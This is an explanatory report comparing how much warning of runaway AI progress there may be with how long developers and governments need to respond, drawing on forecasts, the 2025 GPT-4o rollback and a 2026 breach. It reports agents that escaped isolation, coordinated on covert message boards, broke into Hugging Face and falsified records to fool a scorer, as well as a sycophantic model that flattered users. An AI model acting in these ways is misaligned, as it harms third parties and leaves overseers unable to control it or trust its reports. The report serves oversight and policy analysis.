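# How fast governments and AI developers can respond to runaway AI progress, compared with how much warning they may get

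## What a warning window and a response time are, and how to compare them

Runaway AI progress is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems do so much of AI research that each advance speeds up the next, and years of progress happen within months. Researchers often call it an intelligence explosion. If it began, companies and governments might want to slow it, stop it or undo part of it. Any of these responses could fail by coming too late, because people need time to notice what is happening, become convinced that it is real, decide what to do, act, and check that the action worked.

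In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop. AI systems that can do research enlarge a company's research workforce, since the company can run very many copies at once. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. New chips and data centres take years to build, but improved software can be used in research almost immediately. The main near-term concern is therefore a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without needing more chips.

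Several things slow this loop. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and training a model takes months. Economists summarise part of this balance in a number, r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and fades when r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, though the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says some version of the loop already operates, in the sense that AI companies report faster research from using AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field still divided on whether the loop can become self-sustaining.

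### Why a response can come too late

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers create one through a training run, a computation that takes weeks or months on many chips. The first and usually largest stage of the run is pretraining. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Training can resume from any checkpoint, so the developer can halt a run without losing the work already done.

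Companies often use a finished model internally before anyone outside sees it. Internal deployment means use of a model inside the company that made it, including for AI research, whether or not the public has access. Research automation happens through internal deployment, and Chan and colleagues warn that it could go a long way without outsiders knowing. If a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, the model has open weights, and no later order can recall them. More capable systems might also copy themselves onto computers their operators don't control and keep running, in which case switching off the original would change little.

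The warning window is the time between the first observable sign of runaway AI progress and the last point at which a response would still prevent the harm. A sign can be observable for weeks before anyone notices it. The usable window is the part of the warning window that remains once the people who can act have noticed the sign and accepted it as real. Response latency is the time from the observable sign to when the response takes effect.

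The start and end of the warning window are both hard to date. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method from intelligence agencies that separates indicators (behaviours that would in theory signal trouble) from indications (documented cases of those behaviours). Their scale covers loss of control, one of the harms that runaway progress might bring. It runs from level 0 (normal operation) to level 5 (corrective measures no longer work), and at level 1 the behaviours appear only in research settings. They expect control to be lost gradually. If they are right, a response that misses the window may still limit the damage. Giving the window a single end date is therefore a simplification, but a useful one because it provides a date to compare a response time with.

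### The five stages of a response

Latency divides into detection, assessment, decision, implementation and verification.

The detection delay is the time between a warning sign appearing and someone who can act on it learning of it. Its length depends on who has to act. A company's staff may see a jump in research speed on an internal chart months before a regulator hears of it, so the detection delay can be much longer for a government order than for a voluntary halt.

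Assessment means working out what the sign indicates, and even the routine part is slow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs each model about a thousand times on a set of tasks. The runs should take about a day, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and human reviewers must check whether the model cheated.

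Interpretation can take far longer. In November 2026 METR published an estimate that scores on a benchmark index kept by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025. The estimate came thirteen months after the change began, and the cause was still uncertain. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The assessors had unusual access to the company, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several readings. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

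Better access would not remove the whole delay. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random intervals, and under acceleration each one raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by an amount ℓ. The observer needs roughly (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3) improvements, where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error. With the paper's illustrative growth figures and improvements of 10% each, ℓ is about 0.037, so the observer needs about 29 improvements. Under acceleration, those 29 improvements would take up about two-thirds of the expected time before growth in the model becomes infinite. These results describe a model and are not forecasts, but the model's observer sees every improvement immediately, which real observers do not.

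Decision is the stage in which someone with authority chooses a response. A chief executive may do this in an afternoon, but the stage takes much longer if the response needs a new law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the US Congress can take several years to act. Most of this stage can be removed by a pre-authorized trigger, which is a condition set in advance that starts a response without a new decision or law.

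Implementation is carrying out the response, such as stopping a training run, withdrawing a model or cutting off access to chips. Verification is checking that a company or state is doing what it agreed or was ordered to do. It counts toward the response time because some responses have no effect without it. If several developers each agree to stop only if the others do, each has a reason to carry on until it can confirm that the others have stopped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the verification systems behind past arms treaties took decades to build. It adds that a single company can pause at once but accomplishes much less by pausing alone.

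Some of these stages can overlap. Assessment has to wait for detection, and implementation has to wait for a decision, but lawyers can draft an order while evaluators are still testing, and inspectors can check the first data centre while engineers shut down the second. A government or company can also order a provisional halt and finish the assessment during it, though some halts will turn out to have been unnecessary. Where stages overlap, latency is the calendar time from start to finish, not the sum of the stages' durations. The slow preparations for verification (inspection rights, trained staff, equipment) can be made years before any warning sign, if someone starts them that early.

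### Testing whether a response fits

A response fits if decision, implementation and verification together take less than the usable window.

If a warning window is 120 days, and detecting the sign and agreeing that it is real takes 60 of them, the usable window is the remaining 60. A response that needs 20 days for the decision, 15 for implementation and 20 for verification takes 55 days, so it fits with five days to spare. If the decision takes 35 days instead, the response takes 70 days and finishes ten days late. The response time has to be compared with the usable window, because comparing 70 days with the full 120 would wrongly suggest that the response fits. The same 70-day response would fit if detection and assessment took 45 days, leaving 75.

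Each week that officials wait for better evidence leaves them one week less to act on it. Amodei mentions an older form of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

Nobody knows how long the window would be, so it helps to compare a response with several lengths. Four months, eighteen months and five years are convenient reference points, not forecasts. If noticing the problem and agreeing to act take up half the window, the 70-day response is too slow for the four-month window, which leaves about 60 days, but it fits easily in the other two.

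The test also needs the right response time, which people often confuse with two other durations. Suppose that on day 5 a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model. The company switches the model off on day 10, the regulator confirms this on day 12, and a court restores the model on day 40. The time to the first official act is five days, the time to the confirmed effect is twelve days, and the effect then lasts 28 days. Only the twelve days belong in the fitting test. Whatever the withdrawal was meant to make time for, such as a repair or a safety test, has to happen within the 28 days. With a law, the time between its signing and the date its duties become binding can be longer than the entire usable window.

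### What grows during a delay

A delay does more harm when the problem is growing exponentially. A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a delay of L days. The same formula describes how COVID-19 cases grew while governments hesitated in early 2020.

For AI, the best-known doubling quantity is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that this length had been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months earlier. At the four-month rate, it would grow about 11-fold, or 2^(14/4), over a delay of 14 months. Starting from Anthropic's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, the time horizon would reach about 136 hours, or more than three working weeks.

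The result depends heavily on the doubling time, because it is part of the exponent. METR (2026) published three values for it in January, which differ by where the count of models starts.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | about 4.5-fold |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | about 9.6-fold |
| 4 months | Anthropic, June 2026 | about 11-fold |
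| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | about 28-fold |

The choice of period matters more here than errors in timing the human testers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error of that size would change 11-fold to between 9-fold and 15-fold. The horizon lengths themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

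Eleven-fold growth in task length means that a model can complete, half the time, software or research tasks that take humans eleven times as long. It does not mean that AI research goes eleven times faster or that the danger is eleven times greater. METR (2026) explained that doubling this time horizon does not double the degree of automation, since the remaining failures may be more complicated and take more human work to fix. Horizons also differ enormously between kinds of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

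The largest gap concerns judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task with no automatic answer key, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline" within a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that measurement is also becoming harder. The task set METR was using in May 2026 gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, far short of the 136 hours in the example.

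The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, a weakness that matters most when progress is runaway. In a full-automation scenario from Chan and colleagues, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Five doublings then fit into 14 months, giving 32-fold growth, compared with about ninefold if every doubling took 4.5 months. Watching closely would not make it much easier to predict when such a process will end. In the model that Li and colleagues studied, uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to that time, even for an observer who knows every parameter. A forecast of ten months, give or take four, would eventually become a forecast of one month, give or take twelve days.

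## How long the warning might be: the published estimates

Most published forecasts estimate the time between two levels of AI capability, such as the automation of AI research and superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work). This interval is not the same as the warning window, because warning signs might appear well before AI reaches the first level, and the chance to respond might end before it reaches the second. The forecasts still indicate how fast AI could advance, and so how long the window could plausibly be.

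### After full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, models what happens after a company deploys AI that can do all of its research. For illustration, they suppose that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They then hold its computing power constant and simulate how quickly its software improves.

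The result depends on three parameters. The first is the initial speed-up, or how many times faster software improves just after deployment than it did in 2020–2024. Forethought estimates this at 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The second is r, the returns to research effort, which Forethought estimates at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is the distance to effective limits, or how much more efficient software can still become. Forethought estimates this at 6 to 16 factors of ten, each corresponding to about one year of recent AI progress.

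Because all three values are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each parameter from its range and calculating the resulting course of progress. In each run, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is between 0 and 1 and is lower when extra researchers working in parallel add less. At the median r of 1.2, a doubling takes at least 89% as long as the previous one, so the acceleration is fairly gentle. The model also lowers r a little after every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit on software efficiency, so every simulated explosion eventually slows down.

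The share of runs that reach a given result is its estimated probability:

| AI progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years' worth or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is about how long it took to get from GPT-2, an early language model, to ChatGPT. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from computing power. With computing power fixed, three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software progress. If software progress is steadily 8 times faster, that takes nine months. Fitting it into four months requires software progress to be 18 times faster on average, so either the initial jump in speed has to be unusually large or the later acceleration has to be strong.

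The evidence behind these inputs is thin. The initial speed-up is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. They expected overall progress to go about 5 times faster when asked for a single figure, but their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up implied 14 times. The distance to effective limits is even more of a guess, and Davidson and Houlden had little confidence in the exact percentages. The estimates hold computing power constant, which probably makes them too slow. They also assume that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risk, so they are too fast for a company that would.

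The figures also leave out any time before full automation. A government that recognised the danger a year earlier would have an extra year to respond, while one that recognised it some weeks after full automation would already have lost part of the four months.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, measures time from a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Humans may still be better at choosing what to investigate. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in research taste (the judgment to pick promising directions and experiments) and so makes human researchers obsolete.

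The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a wide range of times from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, 26% of simulations take less than a year and 43% take less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. This leaves a 40% chance that it takes more than three years or never happens. Some simulations go from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration stops until more computing power arrives. If only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would be quicker than the last in 38% of simulations, and would take 20% longer than the last in the median case.

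The group's dates have moved a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. In that month's revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group also began to account for better software producing a better model only after a new training run, which made very fast explosions less likely in its forecasts.

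Then, in November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used its figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up the company's progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All the forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, less than fourteen months away. They had written the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that any error would overturn the main conclusion.

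The AI Futures Project also used a figure of 18 months in *How to pace the US frontier*, its August 2026 proposals for slowing American AI development. This is the time, with development at full speed, from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, a stage short of superintelligence. The group chose the number to illustrate a risk calculation and said it was highly uncertain about the true speed.

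### Reasons to expect years

Thomas Kwa's much simpler model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, gives a slower approach to full automation. It has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. In Kwa's model, the tasks that AI cannot do always limit the pace of research. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, humans concentrate on the rest, and their effective labour grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles their effective labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

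Kwa assumed that AI could already do between a quarter and half of the tasks in January 2026. On that assumption, the median date for 99% automation was 2032, about six years later. Several of the model's assumptions were deliberately conservative. For instance, automation never reaches 100%, and research taste has no separate role. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work and presents it as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast AI improves afterwards. Even so, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

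Forecasts of economy-wide automation are later still. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming this happens within the century. The poll predates METR's November assessment. The poll's milestone is also far more demanding than automating AI research, so an intelligence explosion inside an AI company could come decades earlier.

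The main argument for a slow process is that researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and a thousandfold increase in researchers does not bring a thousandfold increase in chips. In a 2025 argument that Forethought discusses, Erdil and Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last beyond one tenfold gain in efficiency, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. Growth would then depend on new chips and data centres, which require factories, investment and electricity. Training data could also run short, which is one reason Lifland chose later dates than the AI Futures Model gave.

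The November assessment weakened the most extreme version of this argument but not the moderate one. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although its training compute did not grow any faster, so extra research labour evidently helps even without extra chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) points out that the need for experiments could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Companies may also discover some algorithms only when they train at larger scales. Davidson now expects full automation considerably sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, and thinks it could go either way.

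### Whether a window has already opened

Pretraining loss is one place to look for signs that runaway progress began in 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. All were measured on the same sample of the company's code. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

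Since the test sample stayed the same, the break is good evidence that something changed in OpenAI's pretraining, but it does not show that AI caused the change. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. That would produce the same steep line, but the line would later level off.

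The loss record is also weak evidence of what the finished models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break. On 5 December METR suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual research.

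The loss data are equally consistent with a window that opened in February 2026 and with one company's recovery from earlier failures. Either way, outsiders saw the break nine months after it happened. Pachocki said OpenAI had hesitated to publish the numbers because they give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

The evidence from Anthropic can also be read in several ways. METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. After the assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar doubling in 2024, when reinforcement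 learning produced the first reasoning models. Anthropic may have got the same gain a year later. One speed-up at each company would not be evidence of a self-reinforcing loop. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the 2024 acceleration in three of four metrics, while the fourth, built from a machine-learning benchmark with tight limits on attempts and tools, followed a single straight line.

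Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes the doubling is real and works out what it would require. Computing power did not grow faster, so software must have improved two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If labour and experiments contribute equally to software, research labour must have risen four to nine times, the square of the software speed-up. Ideas also become harder to find, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a figure of about 12 times. If such gains compound, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

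The same assessment led other people to change their forecasts by very different amounts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from timing different things.

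| Estimate | Start | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Full automation of AI research | Three years' worth of progress | Within 4 months: 40%; within a year: 60% |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 (Lifland) | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Within a year: 30%; within three years: 60% |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | AI that outperforms top experts | 18 months, as an example |
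| METR, February 2026 | Partial automation, January 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 6 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AI ahead in every mainly non-physical occupation | 21 to 24 years |

The short estimates start from the point when AI already does most or all of the research. METR's simpler model ends roughly where Forethought's begins, so both would be consistent with six years of gradual automation followed by four months of explosive progress. This comparison is rough because the AI at the start of Forethought's model may be closer to an excellent coder with mediocre research taste than to a complete researcher.

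Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about bottlenecks. Forethought holds the supply of chips constant and assumes that AI labour can partly make up for the shortage. The AI Futures Project assumes that the supply grows. Kwa assumes that more work on one task can't make up for less work on another, so the tasks that humans still have to do slow down everything else.

None of the end points marks the moment when a response stops working. The AI Futures Project's note on how to define an irreversible AI takeover lists some early thresholds, such as the point when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or when the US government can no longer shut down AI companies. A late threshold, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. The window for responding could therefore close well before superintelligence.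 It could also close without any takeover if chips and capable models spread too widely to control.

### What an ambiguous sign costs

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of an August 2026 document, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just under two and saying that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning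 threshold.

METR published that judgment on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned. Anthropic had the relevant data early, so little of the delay came from detection. Most of it came from deciding how to interpret a number close to two. With 120 days of warning, the same delay would leave one week to decide on a response, implement it and verify it. With eighteen months of warning, it would leave more than fourteen months, and with five years it would hardly matter.

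Waiting for a sign that nobody disputes uses up more of the warning time. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree the Automated Coder has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. But acting on a disputed sign risks an unnecessary halt. If nostalgebraist and gw are right, a halt in 2026 would have interrupted two companies that were catching up with known techniques.

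### The three reference windows

The four-month window represents the faster part of Forethought's results, in which three or more years of AI progress happen within four months of full automation. Forethought puts the chance of this at 40%. The window assumes that nobody accepted any earlier warning sign.

The AI Futures Project gives 18 months as an illustrative time from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts. That is a little longer than the period to the end of 2027 in the group's November forecast. The warning times from Cotra and Christiano, a year or less, fall between the 18-month window and the four-month one.

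The five-year window represents gradual automation, held back by experiments, chips or tasks that only humans can do. METR's simpler model puts 99% automation slightly more than five years after late 2026. Lifland gives a 40% chance that progress from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes more than three years, which also fits this window. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates would allow much longer, but any response that can be completed within five years could also be completed within twenty.

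## How developers notice a problem and withdraw a model: the 2025 ChatGPT rollback and the 2026 Hugging Face breach

A company that runs a model on its own servers can roll it back to an earlier version within a day or two, without a new law or anyone's permission. A rollback would fit easily into a four-month window if the company knew at once that something was wrong. Two incidents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show separately how long it took to notice a problem and how long it took to withdraw the model.

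### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of two post-mortems, that the model also reinforced users' anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

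Before the release, some of the expert testers who try out each OpenAI model by hand warned that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

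In hindsight, a weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added a reward based on those ratings during training, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on the test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Users complained about the model's tone (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear to the company that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the model's instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday they began a full rollback. On Tuesday 29 April the chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying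 users later that day (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). OpenAI later said the rollback took about 24 hours.

The episode lasted five days from the start of the release. OpenAI spent about three of those days noticing and confirming the problem, and most of the rest on the rollback. The response would be longer if counted from the testers' first doubts, but OpenAI has not published when those began.

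People noticed the fault quickly partly because so many of them used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number at 500 million a week. The fault also appeared in ordinary conversation, where anyone could recognise it without special tools.

### The steps of withdrawing a hosted model

OpenAI could make the Sunday-night change quickly because it edited only the system prompt, the written instructions it places ahead of every conversation. Editing the prompt changes the model's behaviour almost immediately, but it does not remove what the model learned in training. OpenAI said the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but it still rolled the model back.

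To roll back a model, a company needs a stored copy of the earlier version. Engineers load that copy onto servers, and routing software sends it a growing share of users' requests. As the share rises, the engineers watch for errors and overloaded machines, and finally take the faulty version off the remaining servers. OpenAI said its rollback took 24 hours because it needed to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. A company in a greater hurry could switch the model off without replacing it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order in June 2026.

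Withdrawing a model is harder when business customers depend on it. Many build a model into their own software and pin a dated version so that their products do not change unexpectedly. Moving ChatGPT's traffic does not affect these customers, because ChatGPT ran its own custom version of GPT-4o, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in a comment on the post-mortem. By his count, that version had received five major updates since launch (Willison, 2025). To withdraw a pinned version, the developer has to disable it. The customer's software then stops working unless the developer redirects its requests to another version, which the customer may never have tested. For this reason, developers usually give long notice before retiring a version, but they could not do so in an emergency.

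Developers also sell models through cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which may run them in their own data centres. Each company that does must withdraw the model from its own systems, and the withdrawal is complete only when the last one finishes. The companies would save time if they arranged an emergency contact and a procedure beforehand.

The last step is to check that the withdrawal worked. Server records can confirm which version is answering requests, but developers need a test for the bad behaviour to confirm that it has gone, and OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy. Returning to a widely used version was safer than releasing a hurried repair, because OpenAI knew how the older version behaved. In runaway AI progress, an older version might be little help, because it could be nearly as capable of speeding up research as the newer one.

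### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models working as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. OpenAI had meant to keep the models isolated from each other and from the internet, but some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the breach.

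The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The count starts with the first message one agent left for others on a shared internal system, which the agents later used as an unsanctioned message board.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message asking other agents for a file | 0 |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | 14 |
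| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the message board; they advise that the test need not stop | 46 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders take the shared system offline | 54 |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents set up a new message board | 56–57 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 60–62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion from an unknown source | 65 |
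| 19 July | A new alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and begins containment | 69 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a last, overlooked checkpoint from the research model's family | 78 |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face's defenders stopped the activity without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

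The alert of 19 July concerned agents that had moved on to OpenAI's own network, and it did not mention Hugging Face either. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and reported that its own records contained the address of an OpenAI system. The companies found the source of the break-in by comparing evidence that neither had seen in full. By then the break-in had been over for a week.

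One team at OpenAI saw some of the agents' communication after 14 days. On-call staff, who could have recommended stopping the test, knew of it after 46 days. The detection delay, as defined here, therefore ended by day 46 at the latest, or earlier if the first team's observation counts. The following 23 days count as assessment, because staff knew about the communication but did not recognise how serious it was.

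OpenAI responded quickly on 5 July but assessed the problem poorly. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it 40 days earlier. Responders took the damaged system offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the weaknesses they had found. Rebuilding the system also happened to wipe the messages. But the agents were communicating again about a day after testing resumed, because the responders had treated the matter as a security fault in one system and had not changed the agents' behaviour.

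OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, though, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in later tests. Some had also been trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, so they might have tried the same thing in any test. To prevent that, someone would probably have had to understand the messages in May, while training was still under way.

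### How fast the agents moved

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour independently. They found that more than 50 agents joined the second message board within a few hours of its first message (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines.

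Four days is a long time to take to find the source of activity that fast, and even a single night without anyone on duty is a long gap. The attack faded on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about it, partly because many of the agents' test runs had ended as scheduled.

The independent investigation cannot show how well OpenAI responded, because OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore excluded the first message board and the company's response, so the timeline of detection relies on OpenAI's own account. That account is more credible because it includes several facts that embarrass the company, and OpenAI reports that it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

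The investigators also found that, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. All the cases they saw were small, and the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. But human investigators use the same records to work out what happened, so falsified records could make future assessments slower.

It took weeks to establish fully what had happened, even though staff cooperated and the records were mostly intact. According to METR (2026), OpenAI was still providing a more complete set of transcripts in mid-August. The two reports came out 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. Perez points out that the reports replaced an initial account in which a single system had gone astray.

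### Incidents that nobody had looked for

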